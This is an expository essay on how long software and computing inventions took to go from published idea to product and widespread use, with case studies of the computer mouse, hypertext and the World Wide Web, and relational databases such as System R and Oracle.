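# How long software and computing inventions took to become products

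## Four dates that define a lag

An innovation lag is the time between the invention of a technology and its arrival on the market or in general use. Online shopping, for example, depends on several inventions that are decades old. Hypertext is text with links that a reader can follow. A relational database keeps the shop's stock and orders in tables. Packet switching cuts data into small blocks that travel separately through a network. Public-key cryptography lets two computers encrypt what they send each other without first sharing a secret key. Each of these was described in writing years before anyone sold it, and was on sale for years before most people relied on it.

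Writers on the subject get very different numbers for the same invention, mostly because they start and stop the clock at different events. Four dates cover nearly all of the choices:

- The published idea is the first public description from which a skilled person could understand the invention.
- The working prototype is the first version that ran and did the essential job, however slowly or for however few users.
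- The first commercial product is the first version that someone sold, or offered as a service, to customers outside the organisation that built it.
- Widespread use is use by about half of the people, firms or traffic that the invention suits.

A lag is the number of years between two of these dates. Four dates make six possible lags, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which two dates it spans.

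The length of the lag depends on how its start and end are defined. In the magazine essay *Forward into the Past*, Bill Buxton (2004), a designer and researcher of input devices, wrote that the liquid-crystal display took about 116 years to go from discovery to mass market. He counted from 1888, when the Austrian botanist Friedrich Reinitzer discovered liquid crystals. But Reinitzer's discovery did not show anyone how to build a display. The American company RCA produced the first prototype display in 1968, and Optel began making watches with liquid-crystal displays in 1970, so the lag from working prototype to first commercial product was about two years.

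### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists divide the same stretch of time into three parts. In *Innovation*, Fagerberg (2003) defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as the first commercialisation of that idea. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among the people or firms that might adopt it. Fagerberg adds that a lag of several decades between invention and innovation is "not uncommon".

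The distinction is usually associated with the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter (1934), in *The Theory of Economic Development*, called inventions "economically irrelevant" until someone puts them into practice. He considered this a separate task from inventing that required different aptitudes. He also held that an entrepreneur's innovation need not involve an invention.

The third term, diffusion, is harder to find in Schumpeter. Godin (2013) points out in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* that Schumpeter used the word only once, wrote instead about firms imitating other firms, and went almost directly from innovations to their effects on the business cycle. Godin finds a sequence running from invention to diffusion among American anthropologists of the 1920s, who were arguing over whether similar customs in distant societies had arisen separately or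 had travelled. Economists arrived at their own versions around 1950, and Godin leaves open whether they borrowed the idea. One of them, Rupert Maclaurin, proposed statistics for every step in 1953, including how long an invention takes to gain mass acceptance. Schumpeter's distinction had chiefly separated the inventor's role from the entrepreneur's, and Maclaurin and his contemporaries turned it into steps that could be timed.

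The four dates fit this scheme with two adjustments. Invention covers both the published idea and the working prototype, since economists do not generally require an invention to have run. These get separate dates because a clear description may wait years for a machine that can carry it out. Innovation corresponds to the first commercial product. Diffusion is a process with no natural end, so dating it requires a threshold. Using half is a convention, and a tenth or nine tenths would be just as legitimate but would give different lags, so the date should appear with the measured share where one is available.

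### The computer mouse

The lag for the mouse depends heavily on these choices. *The Long Nose of Innovation* (Buxton, 2008) gives this chronology. William English and Douglas Engelbart, of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, built the first mouse around 1965. By 1968 the National Research Council of Canada had copied it, with their help, for a music and animation system. Around 1973 Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center adopted a version for the Alto, an in-house computer. In 1980 a Pittsburgh company, Three Rivers, released the PERQ-1, a workstation that Buxton believed was the first computer on the market to use a mouse. The Macintosh brought the mouse to public attention in January 1984, and it became "ubiquitous" with Windows 95, in 1995.

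Counting from 1965, the mouse took 15 years to become a commercial product, 19 years to become well known and 30 years to come into widespread use. Buxton used the 30-year figure to support a wider claim that lags of 20 or 30 years are normal in computing. Someone arguing that computing moves quickly could use the 15-year figure just as accurately. The point at which the mouse became well known is not one of the four dates, since a device can be famous while few people own one.

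These dates are also simplified. The prototype's date is the least uncertain, but Buxton had put it at 1964 in his 2004 essay, and the Doug Engelbart Institute agrees, so the 30 years may be 31. Engelbart thought of the mouse in 1961, during a conference session on computer graphics, and wrote the idea in his private notebook, which does not count as publication. The research group reported on its tests of pointing devices in July 1965, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, and a journal paper followed in March 1967. Both came after the working prototype. The order of the list above is therefore only the usual one, and a lag measured from publication can be shorter than one measured from the prototype.

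The sources disagree most about the first commercial product. The University of York's *ICL PERQ 1* says the PERQ came with a graphics tablet because no mice were on sale until 1982. That date cannot be quite right, because Xerox sold its Star workstation with a mouse in 1981. Scientific American's *The Origin of the Computer Mouse* treats the Star as the first computer sold with one.

Buxton's later timeline, *Some Milestones in Computer Input Devices* (2011), which he was still revising in 2023, names the Rollkugel ("rolling ball") from the German electronics company Telefunken as the first mouse to ship commercially, in 1968. Its inventor, Rainer Mallebrein, had been working on displays for air traffic control, where operators moved a marker on the screen with a trackball, a large ball fixed in the console. He wanted a device that would work on an ordinary university desk, and turned the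 trackball over so that the ball rolled on the table. He did not know of Engelbart's work at the time. He told Steinbach (2018), in *Oral History of Rainer Mallebrein*, that this was in 1966 and that the device cost perhaps 1,500 marks with its electronics.

The date of the Rollkugel's first sale is uncertain. *From hand to computer*, by the German computer museum HNF, says it was offered with Telefunken's TR 440 mainframe from 1968. But the owner of one of the few surviving units, who documents it on the site e-basteln, could not establish when Telefunken first sold one. The earliest installation he considers verifiable is a set of four at a Munich computing centre in 1972.

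| Candidate for the first commercial product | Year | Years after the 1964 prototype | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefunken Rollkugel, on offer | 1968 | 4 | No confirmed sale this early |
| Telefunken Rollkugel, installed in Munich | 1972 | 8 | Earlier sales are possible |
| Three Rivers PERQ-1 | 1980 | 16 | May have come with a tablet only |
| Xerox Star | 1981 | 17 | First only if Telefunken does not count |

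The definition above requires a sale to an outside customer. The earliest such sale with firm support dates from 1972, which reduces the lag from prototype to product from Buxton's 15 years to about eight. This figure is open to objection because it starts with the Californian prototype and ends with a sale by Telefunken, whose engineers developed their mouse independently. Telefunken's device went from invention to a documented customer in about six years. The line of work that led from Engelbart through Xerox to the Macintosh did not reach the market until 1980 or 1981, 16 or 17 years after the prototype. Six or eight years is the better figure for how soon a customer could get a mouse, and 16 or 17 for how long one laboratory's work took to reach the market.

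The date of widespread use is no firmer. Buxton offered no measured share for 1995, and "ubiquitous" is his own judgement. The Computer History Museum's *The Mouse* uses the same word but says the device became ubiquitous within 20 years of Engelbart's 1970 patent, so by 1990 at the latest. Scientific American describes a spread that continued through the 1990s and into the next decade. These accounts may differ partly because they refer to different populations. Half of the people who worked at a personal computer is a much smaller group than half of all adults, and a mouse is useful only to people who have a computer. A count of the personal computers in use, with and without a mouse, would settle the date for people who worked at one.

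Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg raised a more basic objection to all such dating in a 1986 paper quoted by Fagerberg. They thought it "a serious mistake" to treat an innovation as one well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. Most important innovations change drastically after their introduction, they argued, and the later improvements may matter more economically than the original. The mouse changed in this way. English's prototype was a wooden block with two wheels and one button, Telefunken's had a ball, and by 1982 optical mice were on sale. The mouse's starting date is also unclear. Engineers at Ferranti Canada built a trackball in 1952, and if Mallebrein's device was only a trackball turned over, one could count from that year and get a lag of 43 years.

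The dates are still useful despite this objection, as long as whoever assigns them defines the invention's essential job and keeps to that definition. The mouse's job is to move a marker on a screen by sliding a hand-held object across a desk, which the 1964 prototype did and the 1952 trackball did not. The objection also affects how to interpret a long lag. Buxton thinks most of the work in an innovation goes into refining the idea after somebody has had it, so the 30 years were largely spent on development rather than on finding buyers for a finished invention.

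The mouse is hardware, which limits what it can show about software. Telefunken had to buy position encoders from a French supplier, and Mallebrein remembered contacts that oxidised and gave false readings. A program has no contacts to oxidise, and copying it costs almost nothing. But part of the 30-year lag was due to software, because few people had any use for a mouse until their computers ran graphical programs. Scientific American credits Windows and the web browser with hastening the mouse's spread.

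### Using past lags to forecast

Lags interest forecasters as well as historians. A forecaster can estimate how a new case will go from a set of past cases, called a reference class, just as a family planning to renovate a kitchen might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Software is an obvious candidate for artificial intelligence because AI systems are programs, they reach users over existing networks and on devices people already own, and many of the companies that sell them sell other software too. If software has usually taken decades to go from idea to widespread use, one might expect the same of AI. This is one argument for long AI timelines, meaning forecasts that put AI's major abilities or effects far in the future. The argument depends on choosing the right lag as well as the right class. A forecaster who thinks AI already has its first commercial products should look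 only at how long past software took to go from first commercial product to widespread use. On Buxton's dates for the mouse, that is half of the total lag.

One problem with any set of past cases is selection bias, the error that comes from picking cases because of how they turned out. Buxton's wider claim drew on a report that followed technologies from their inception until they became billion-dollar industries, so a technology that never became one could not appear in it. Such a list misses cases like the Rollkugel. Telefunken installed fewer than 50 of the TR 440 computers that the device went with, and it was almost forgotten until a historian came across it in the company's files in 2009.

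An invention is a censored case if it had not reached its end date when the study stopped, so the study can give only a minimum lag for it. By Buxton's dates, someone studying the mouse in 1990 could have recorded only that it was taking more than 25 years to come into widespread use. Leaving out censored cases makes the average lag too short, because the slowest inventions are the most likely to be censored.

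## From hypertext to the World Wide Web

The World Wide Web is a collection of hypertext documents stored on many separate computers and read over the internet. It began at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which let everyone use its software free of charge in 1993. The Web took between four and 48 years to reach that point, depending on whether one counts from a 1989 proposal, a 1968 demonstration, a 1965 conference paper or a 1945 essay. Choosing a figure requires working out what each author described, whether anyone could have built it, and whether it was the same invention as the Web.

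### Four descriptions of linked documents

In *As We May Think* (1945), Vannevar Bush described a desk he called the memex. Bush, an engineer who directed American wartime research, worried that scientists could no longer find what other scientists had published. The memex would hold its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens. To join two documents, the owner would bring them up side by side and press a key. The desk would then mark each document with a pattern of dots giving the other's index number, so that the owner could later call up one from the other by pressing a single button. A chain of joined documents formed a trail, which the owner could photograph and give to a friend to load into the friend's own memex.

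A skilled reader could understand Bush's design, but building it in 1945 would have been difficult. Microfilm of the time stayed legible when a page was reduced to a twentieth of its height and width, but Bush assumed a reduction to a hundredth. His desk also needed film that recorded new notes without wet processing, but the dry methods then in use were slow. He admitted ignoring "technical difficulties of all sorts". He also knew that a sound idea can come too early. A Pharaoh with complete plans for a car, he wrote, would have strained his kingdom's resources to make one, and it would have broken down on the first trip to Giza.

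The year 1945 is a better starting date than 1931, because joining one document to another was the new part of the memex. Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded* traces the memex to a "rapid selector" for business records that Bush worked on at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1938 and 1940, and mentions a 1931 patent by Emanuel Goldberg that Bush seems not to have known. Those earlier machines were for finding records quickly.

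Ted Nelson, who taught sociology at Vassar College, coined the word "hypertext" in 1963. According to Living Internet's *Ted Nelson Discovers Hypertext*, it first appeared in print in January 1965, in a college newspaper's report of his lecture. That August, Nelson's paper *A File Structure for The Complex, The Changing and the Indeterminate* defined it as material so interconnected that it "could not conveniently be presented or represented on paper". The paper mainly described a way to file such material. The user divides text into entries, puts the entries in lists, and links an entry in one list to an entry in another. The computer keeps the linked pairs in a table that it can read in either direction, so the user can follow a link from a draft to its source or from the source to the draft. Reordering either list leaves the links intact.

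In 1965, a programmer could have written the program Nelson described. Nelson considered the hardware ready and put the price of a small computer with a display and mass memory at $37,000, but he had not written the program. The command language that was to make the file usable was "not yet implemented, nor even fully specified", and he set aside the question of how the user would see the file. He imagined a hypertext that gradually took in the world's written knowledge, but he specified only a file for one person or one office.

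Engelbart's group at SRI, which had built the mouse, had working links by 1968 in its oNLine System, or NLS. Engelbart demonstrated the system in San Francisco that December to about 1,000 people, according to Scientific American. As *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) explains, NLS divided each text into numbered statements, and an author could refer to another statement by its number or by a name. A reader followed a reference by pointing at it with the mouse and asking the system to go there. References by number could break when someone rearranged the text, but names moved with their statements. The system served 12 displays from one shared computer, and Engelbart and English did not intend it for the general public. *NLS/Augment*, a history of the system, calls it the first operational hypertext system. One early user, quoted by the Doug Engelbart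 Institute, remembered it as "our own little web", except that all of it was on one computer.

Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at CERN, wanted links between computers. In 1980 he had written Enquire, a program for linked notes, before he knew that the idea had a name. People typically stayed at CERN for two years and took their knowledge with them when they left. His March 1989 proposal, *Information Management* (Berners-Lee, 1989), described a "web" of linked notes to preserve that knowledge. The system had to work over networks and on different kinds of computer, give access to existing databases, and let separate systems join without central control. He thought industry might offer many solutions within ten years, but CERN needed one sooner.

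Berners-Lee's proposal separated the program that displays documents (the browser) from the program that stores them (the server). It called for a well-defined interface between the two but left the definition for later, so two teams could each have met his requirements with systems that couldn't read each other's documents. According to CERN, his boss, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting" on the proposal. Berners-Lee had a browser running at the end of 1990.

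### Hypertext on sale before the Web

Histories of hypertext often give 1987 as the year it reached the market, because Apple began giving away HyperCard with every Macintosh that year. Users made stacks of cards and linked them to each other. According to the University of Maryland, whose researchers developed a rival called Hyperties, Apple mentioned Bush in its brochures but avoided the word "hypertext".

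Customers could get hypertext much earlier than that. Engelbart's *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems* (1978) reports that SRI opened NLS to outside organisations as a subscription service in 1974. Most of the clients were government bodies that connected over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. In 1977 SRI transferred the business to Tymshare, which marketed the system as AUGMENT. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *About NLS / Augment* dates the system's commercial life from 1978, but the 1974 subscription service already counts as a first commercial product.

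*Hypertext*, Conklin's 1987 survey of the field, describes ZOG, a system that Carnegie Mellon University developed from 1972 and the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson used from 1982. Two of ZOG's developers founded a company in 1981 to sell a successor. From 1985 the computer maker Symbolics supplied its manuals as a hypertext of about 10,000 nodes and 23,000 links, according to the history *Vision and Reality of Hypertext and Graphical User Interfaces*. The program Guide began at the University of Kent in 1982, according to the chapter *Guide* in the same history. Office Workstations Ltd. released it for the Macintosh in 1986, and it became the first popular commercial hypertext system.

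None of these products grew into a worldwide system. Companies typically converted a long manual into hypertext and shipped it on a floppy disk. Two-Bit History's *Birth of the Web* (2018) points out that readers could not follow a link to anything outside the disk. To reach a document elsewhere, a program would have needed an address that meant the same thing on every machine, a way to request the document and a format both machines could read. Berners-Lee found that most systems kept everything in a single database. People working on standards had focused on a format for exchanging finished documents, because publishers wanted to sell hypertext on optical disks.

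Sellers also had little reason to change. A manual on a disk was worth its price even if nobody else owned a copy. A network of linked documents is worth very little to its first few users, because its value to each user rises with the number of other users (a strong network effect). In November 1990 Berners-Lee went to a hypertext conference in Versailles to persuade companies to put their software on the network. In *The day I turned down Tim Berners-Lee*, Ritchie (2011) describes declining to write the Web's browser, although his company's product could already handle very large documents over computer networks. He recalls that the whole World Wide Web was then running on one computer in Berners-Lee's office.

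### Xanadu and the Web

Nelson had been planning a worldwide system, Xanadu, long before this. Everything in it would be stored once and never deleted, and a reader could follow a link from any document to any other. Conklin adds that its designers took great care to protect copyright and account for royalties.

In Xanadu, a historian who wanted to quote a paragraph from a colleague's article would insert a pointer to the paragraph instead of a copy. When someone opened the historian's text, the system would fetch the words from the original article and credit a royalty to the colleague. A reader of the article could also follow the link backwards to the historian's text. If the colleague revised the article, the system would store the changes and keep the original, so the pointer would still lead to the same words.

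On the Web, the historian copies the paragraph and types the article's address next to it. The address, or URL, names the method of communication, the computer to contact and the document wanted. Only the computer that holds the document has to interpret the last part. When a reader clicks the link, the browser sends that computer a short request, and the computer sends back a page of text with formatting marks. Nobody informs the colleague or pays her. If she deletes the article, the reader gets an error message.

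| Feature | Xanadu | The Web | What the Web could do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Readers can follow them from either end | One-way, and they may break | A record of links that all servers share |
| Quotation | Comes from the original, with a royalty | A copy, with no payment | Accounts and billing for authors and readers |
| Storage | Permanent, with every version | The owner can move or delete anything | A guarantee that someone will store everything for ever |

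Xanadu needed all the items in the last column before two strangers could use it as intended. The Web needed only an address format, a simple protocol for requesting documents and a simple way of formatting them. Berners-Lee could leave out copyright enforcement and accounting because, he wrote, exchanging information still mattered more than secrecy at CERN. He had also wanted users to be able to edit pages, and his first browser let them, but the browsers that spread the Web did not.

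The smaller design was easy to install. A system administrator could set up a server overnight without asking anyone's permission, and its pages could immediately link to everyone else's. Early on, people would not write pages until the Web had readers, but it had no pages to attract them. Berners-Lee worked around this at CERN by connecting the laboratory's telephone directory to the Web, and for a while many of his colleagues saw the Web as an odd telephone directory. He also supplied a plain-text browser that ran on almost any terminal, because few people had the expensive NeXT computer he had used for the original browser.

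It is harder to show that the missing features had delayed Xanadu. According to Conklin, its storage system was running by 1987 and available as an online service, though with only a crude program for readers, so the design was at least partly workable. Xanadu also relied on proprietary software, which may have discouraged others from building on it. Gopher, a system of menus from the University of Minnesota, provides better evidence. Like the Web, it was simple and networked and grew exponentially in the early 1990s, but it did not use hypertext. Simplicity therefore seems to have helped such systems spread, but it cannot explain why they spread when they did. Both ran on the internet, which was just opening to business and had only recently connected enough computers; in 1970, a system as simple as the Web would have had few to link.

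*Code and critique* (Stevens, 2023) reports that Nelson has long considered the Web a deeply problematic implementation of his ideas. By his standard, worldwide hypertext is a censored case, because no system with permanent storage, two-way links and automatic royalties has come into general use.

### The 1993 release and early growth

By 1992 large companies were sending people to CERN to ask what would happen to the Web's specifications, because they were already reorganising their businesses around the Web. On 30 April 1993 CERN put the basic software in the public domain, so anyone could use it, change it or sell products based on it without paying royalties. The timing helped the Web, since the University of Minnesota had announced a few weeks earlier that it would charge some users for its Gopher server.

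Mosaic, a browser from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, came out the same year. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) calls it the first browser with a graphical interface, but at least two others, Erwise and ViolaWWW, preceded it. ViolaWWW could run small animated programs inside a page, but its users first had to install a separate programming language, which was a job for a system administrator. Marc Andreessen, one of Mosaic's programmers, had seen ViolaWWW before he worked on Mosaic, which also displayed pictures within the page.

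The daily load on CERN's first web server grew about tenfold a year between July 1991 and July 1994. On a logarithmic chart, the points lie close to a straight line, and Berners-Lee could find no date on it when the Web "exploded". This suggests that neither event of 1993 should get all the credit. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers a single server, and growth might have slowed if CERN had asked for royalties.

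### Which lag to use

| Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's essay, 1945 | CERN's release and Mosaic, 1993 | 48 |
| Nelson's paper, 1965 | HyperCard, 1987 | 22 |
| Nelson's paper, 1965 | NLS subscription service, 1974 | 9 |
| NLS demonstration, 1968 | NLS subscription service, 1974 | 6 |
| Berners-Lee's proposal, 1989 | CERN's release and Mosaic, 1993 | 4 |

The 48-year figure has some support because the influence is well documented. Nelson quoted Bush's description of the memex at length and began by trying to design something like it. Bush also influenced Engelbart, and Berners-Lee cited Nelson. But the memex ran no program, and much of the wait was for computers with screens, so the figure is a poor measure of how long software takes. It also treats two different inventions as one. When Nelson updated the memex for digital technology in *As We Will Think* (1972), he included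 a network to deliver documents, whereas the owner of Bush's memex would have bought them on film. If a shared idea is enough, it is hard to say how far back to start counting. Conklin considers the Talmud, with its layers of commentary, an ancient prototype of hypertext.

Nine years, ending with the NLS service, is a better figure for the lag than 22, because a first commercial product only has to do the job and be on sale. The 22-year figure ends in 1987, when HyperCard brought hypertext to ordinary Macintosh owners, but hypertext had been sold before then. The case for using HyperCard is that it did roughly the same job as Nelson's file, linking pieces of text on one computer. NLS is a weaker match because Engelbart had started his own plans in 1959, independently of Nelson, and his customers were paying for a whole office system in which links were one feature among many. Someone who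 wants a product that people bought mainly for its hypertext might choose Guide, which makes the lag 21 years.

Four years is a reasonable figure for the Web because the 1989 proposal led directly to the system CERN released. The lag is short partly because hypertext and the internet already worked when Berners-Lee started. It is shorter still if the invention is defined more narrowly as a browser that shows pictures within the page, since Mosaic took only months. The four-year figure also counts free software as a product, because CERN and the makers of Mosaic were giving theirs away. Companies began selling browsers in 1994, so the lag from published idea to first commercial product is five years.

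These disputes suggest a rule. As with the mouse, the job that the finished product does for its users should be written down before any dates are considered. The start date is then when an idea for something that would do that whole job was published. If nobody could have built it with the parts then available, the report should also give the year the parts became available, because the wait until then depended on progress elsewhere.

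For a program that lets a reader follow links between documents, the rule gives a start date of 1965 and a lag of nine years to the first commercial product. For the Web, the start date depends on whether the job description requires that there be no central control. If the job is to follow links between computers that belong to different people, with no central control, the start date is 1989 and the lag to the first browsers on sale is five years. Without that requirement, the start date could be 1972, because the abstract of Nelson's paper from that year already describes a digital network delivering hypertexts to readers, and the lag would be 22 years.

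## From relational theory to database products

Relational databases have a clearer start date than hypertext. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) proposed that users should see a database as a set of tables and ask for data without knowing how the computer stored it. Edgar Codd was a mathematician at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, California. The rule proposed for hypertext requires defining the product before dating it. A relational database holds data in tables and works out how to find or change the data a user specifies. Customers could probably buy such a product six years after Codd's paper, and certainly after nine. IBM took about 11 years to put its main relational technology on sale.

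### Tables instead of routes

In 1970 a programmer had to know the route to each record in a database. IBM's Information Management System (IMS), which the National Research Council's *The Rise of Relational Databases* (1999) dates to 1968, arranged records in trees, with some filed beneath others. Competing products linked records in networks, and programs followed pointers from one record to the next. Charles Bachman, who designed the pioneering network database at General Electric, gave a 1973 lecture titled "The Programmer as Navigator".

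Codd objected that programs broke when someone rearranged the data. He imagined a company that records its parts, its projects and the quantity of each part committed to each project. The company could file the projects under the parts, file the parts under the projects, or use one of three other arrangements. If a program to list the parts for project Alpha was written for one of the five arrangements, it would fail on at least three of the other four. It would look for a file that did not exist, or never open the file that held the answer.

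In a simple relational version, the company keeps one table of parts:

| Part number | Name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bolt |
| 2 | Bracket |
| 3 | Hinge |

A second table holds the commitments:

| Project | Part number | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 | 400 |
| Alpha | 3 | 20 |
| Beta | 1 | 150 |

To list the parts for Alpha, a user could write the following request in SQL, a language that Don Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce designed at IBM a few years after Codd's paper:

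```
SELECT name, quantity
FROM parts, commitments
WHERE parts.part_number = commitments.part_number
AND project = 'Alpha'
```

The answer is 400 bolts and 20 hinges. The request contains no pointer or index and connects the tables only by part number, so it still works after somebody re-sorts the rows or adds an index. Codd also wanted designers to move any list inside a record, such as an employee's past salaries, into its own table. This process, which he called normalisation, produces many small tables that the software then has to join again.

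*The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997) is a transcript of a meeting of people who had worked on IBM's relational databases. Chamberlin, who had been his group's expert on network databases, recalled hearing Codd speak in the early 1970s. Codd wrote requests such as "find the employees who earn more than their managers" in one line, where Chamberlin would have expected a five-page program.

Some skilled readers could not follow the paper. Irving Traiger, who later worked with Codd, couldn't understand it. Roger Sippl, who founded the database company Informix, said at the meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Plenary 1* (2007) that he gave up on Codd's papers and learned the model from textbooks by Chris Date. But Date, then at IBM in England, understood the paper when it came out and began designing extensions to a programming language around it. That is enough to count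 the paper as publishing the idea. Date thinks an IBM research report that Codd wrote in August 1969 deserves the credit instead. Counting from that report would make every lag a year longer.

### Finding a fast route

Codd's paper did not discuss how to build a relational database, which turned out to be hard. An IMS programmer chose the route to the data and could pick a fast one. In a relational database, the user specifies only what data they want, so the software has to choose the route, and a bad choice can multiply the work.

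In 1973 IBM's San Jose laboratory began a full-scale prototype, later named System R. In 1979 *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System*, by Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues, described how System R chose a way to carry out a request. A component called the optimiser estimated the work that different ways would take and picked the one that needed the least. The estimate was the number of pages of data to fetch, plus a weighted count of the rows that the storage software would return.

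The order in which the software joins tables can make a large difference. Ingram and Pottinger illustrate this in *Access Path Selection in a Relational DBMS* with tables of 100, 50 and two rows. Suppose the 100 rows are commitments of parts to projects, the 50 are parts, and the two are suppliers that have gone bankrupt. The company buys five parts from each of ten suppliers, and each part appears in two commitments. It wants to know which projects are waiting for parts from a bankrupt supplier. The simplest way to join two tables is to compare every row of one with every row of the other and keep the matching pairs.

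| Order | Comparisons in first join | Rows kept | Comparisons in second join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments with parts, then bankrupt suppliers | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 5,200 |
| Parts with bankrupt suppliers, then commitments | 50 × 2 = 100 | 10 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 1,100 |

Both orders produce the same 20 rows. The second needs about a fifth of the comparisons because it discards 40 of the 50 parts at the start. System R could use indexes to avoid most of these comparisons, but its formula for the method had the same form. It multiplied the work of finding one row's matches in the second table by the number of rows kept from the first, then added the work of reading the first table.

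The optimiser had to predict how many rows a join would keep before running it. System R stored the number of rows in each table and the number of different values in each index. In the example, the parts come from ten different suppliers, so System R would estimate that a tenth of the 50 × 2 possible pairs match, which gives the correct figure of ten. This method works when values are evenly spread. If neither column had an index, System R assumed that one pair in ten would match.

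The number of possible join orders also grows quickly, from six for three tables to 40,320 for eight. System R first found the way to join each pair of tables that took the least work, then added a third table to the best pairs, and continued until it had included every table. Eight tables have at most 256 subsets to consider, although the optimiser sometimes kept several plans for one subset because they delivered the rows in different useful orders. Selinger and colleagues report that it could plan an eight-table join in a few seconds. In early tests, its estimates of the work involved were often wrong in absolute terms, but it still chose the best plan in a large majority of cases.

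Planning also took time, about as much as 5 to 20 database retrievals for a join of two tables. Raymond Lorie, another member of the team, proposed translating each request into machine code once and storing the result, so that a program could run it thousands of times without planning again. The team threw out a lot of code to adopt his idea. Chamberlin considered it one of the main reasons for System R's success, because most people already liked the relational model but doubted it could be fast enough.

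### The prototypes at IBM and Berkeley

The first working relational database came before System R. The University of Cambridge lecture notes *The DB world in 1970* identify it as IS/1, which IBM's scientific centre at Peterlee, England, built between 1970 and 1972. If a prototype only has to answer queries, the lag from published idea to working prototype was about two years. IS/1's successor could handle large amounts of data but was in practice read-only, because updating was hard. A prototype that could meet the needs of a business such as a shop, which has to record orders as well as look them up, came later.

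System R went through three phases. In 1974 and 1975 the team built a quick version to show the idea was feasible, using a storage program that Lorie had written earlier. That program kept pointers to values instead of the values themselves, so fetching a row required following one pointer after another. The team abandoned this code and wrote a complete version that many people could use at the same time. The last phase was a set of trials, which the National Research Council dates to 1978 and 1979.

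The first outside installation came slightly earlier, in 1977, seven years after Codd's paper, when the aircraft-engine maker Pratt & Whitney began using System R to keep track of parts and supplies. The drug company Upjohn used it to store the results of clinical experiments, and Boeing joined after a delay of about a year. IBM ran these as joint studies and did not offer System R for general sale, so Pratt & Whitney had a working prototype rather than a commercial product. The System R team was small, averaging about 15 people according to McJones, and wrote some 80,000 lines of code.

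Chamberlin and his colleagues published their own evaluation of System R in 1981. The Register's *Codd almighty! How IBM cracked System R* recounts that testers found the system slow but said that a database was easier to design, load and change than in the older hierarchical systems. In their evaluation, Chamberlin and his colleagues said that the loss of speed from joining many small tables should be weighed against the benefits of normalisation.

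Michael Blasgen, one of the project's managers, remembered the performance more favourably, telling the reunion that no database could beat System R on short, repetitive transactions such as bank withdrawals. Both accounts may be right, since a short transaction touches few rows and its plan is ready in advance, while a query that spans several tables has to join them. But Blasgen had written the relational version of the banking test himself and admitted taking liberties with it. His version left the account records unsorted until it was time to print bills, while IMS kept them sorted throughout.

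At the University of California, Berkeley, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong started a competing project, Ingres, in 1973. They first raised money to build a geographic database for the university's economists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Office of Naval Research refused to fund them because they were already supporting database research elsewhere. The National Science Foundation and three military agencies agreed to fund them. The group never had more than five or six programmers at a time. When Blasgen saw Ingres in 1975, it could answer queries but not update data.

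Berkeley distributed about 1,000 copies of the Ingres source code, many to universities that were adopting Unix, the operating system it ran on. Ingres was a poor basis for a business because, as Stonebraker described it, it was an unsupported database on an unsupported operating system, with no COBOL, the standard language for business programs. The Register names one significant commercial user, the New York Telephone Company. In 1980 Stonebraker started a company, Relational Technology, to sell Ingres.

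The National Research Council concludes that relational databases would probably have reached the market without federal funding, but later. The council wrote its case study to illustrate what that funding had contributed, so it was looking for such an effect. But the later careers of the Ingres programmers support its conclusion. Robert Epstein, the project's chief programmer, co-founded the database companies Britton-Lee and Sybase, and others built a relational system at Tandem Computers.

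### Dating the products

Oracle is the best-known candidate for the first commercial product, but sources disagree on its date. Oracle's *History of SQL* gives 1979, while IBM's *The relational database* gives 1977. The later date is more credible. Larry Ellison, Bob Miner and Ed Oates founded the company in 1977, which probably explains IBM's date. According to Ken Jacobs, who joined Oracle in 1981, an IBM paper on SQL inspired the founders. That paper came out in November 1976, so a small firm then doing contract programming would have had to turn it into a product within about a year. The first release was called Version 2 because Ellison didn't think anybody would buy a Version 1, and the first customer was the Central Intelligence Agency.

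Oracle claims in its documentation only to have released the first commercial version of SQL, and relational databases that used other languages were available earlier. Mike Humphries, who worked for the computer time-sharing company Tymshare in the 1970s, told the Computer History Museum meeting that Tymshare began developing a product called Magnum in 1974 and offered it to customers in 1976. It had a query language, and one of his customers ran orders and billing on it. This account rests on one man's memory after 30 years, and Humphries did not say whether Magnum chose its own routes to the data. If it did, it has the best claim to be the first commercial relational database.

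IBM also had an earlier relational product, Query by Example. Its inventor, Moshe Zloof, remembered it having about 150 customers in 1975. That date is probably too early, because Zloof did not publish a description of the language until that year.

IBM released SQL/DS, which reused much of System R's code, in 1981. The National Research Council gives the year as 1980, but that may be wrong, since it also dates Codd's 1981 Turing Award to 1980. IBM says DB2, which ran on its large mainframes, first shipped in 1983. Don Haderle, DB2's technical lead, said 1983, 1984 or 1985, "depending upon who's counting".

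| Event | Year | Years after Codd's paper |
|---|---|---|
| IS/1 prototype finished | 1972 | 2 |
| Magnum offered to customers | 1976 | 6 |
| System R installed at Pratt & Whitney | 1977 | 7 |
| Oracle on sale | 1979 | 9 |
| SQL/DS on sale | 1981 | 11 |
| DB2 first shipped | 1983 | 13 |

Nine years is the safer figure for the lag from published idea to first commercial product, because Oracle's date is much better supported than Magnum's. The six-year figure based on Magnum may well be correct. As with hypertext, a little-known time-sharing service seems to have preceded the product named in most histories.

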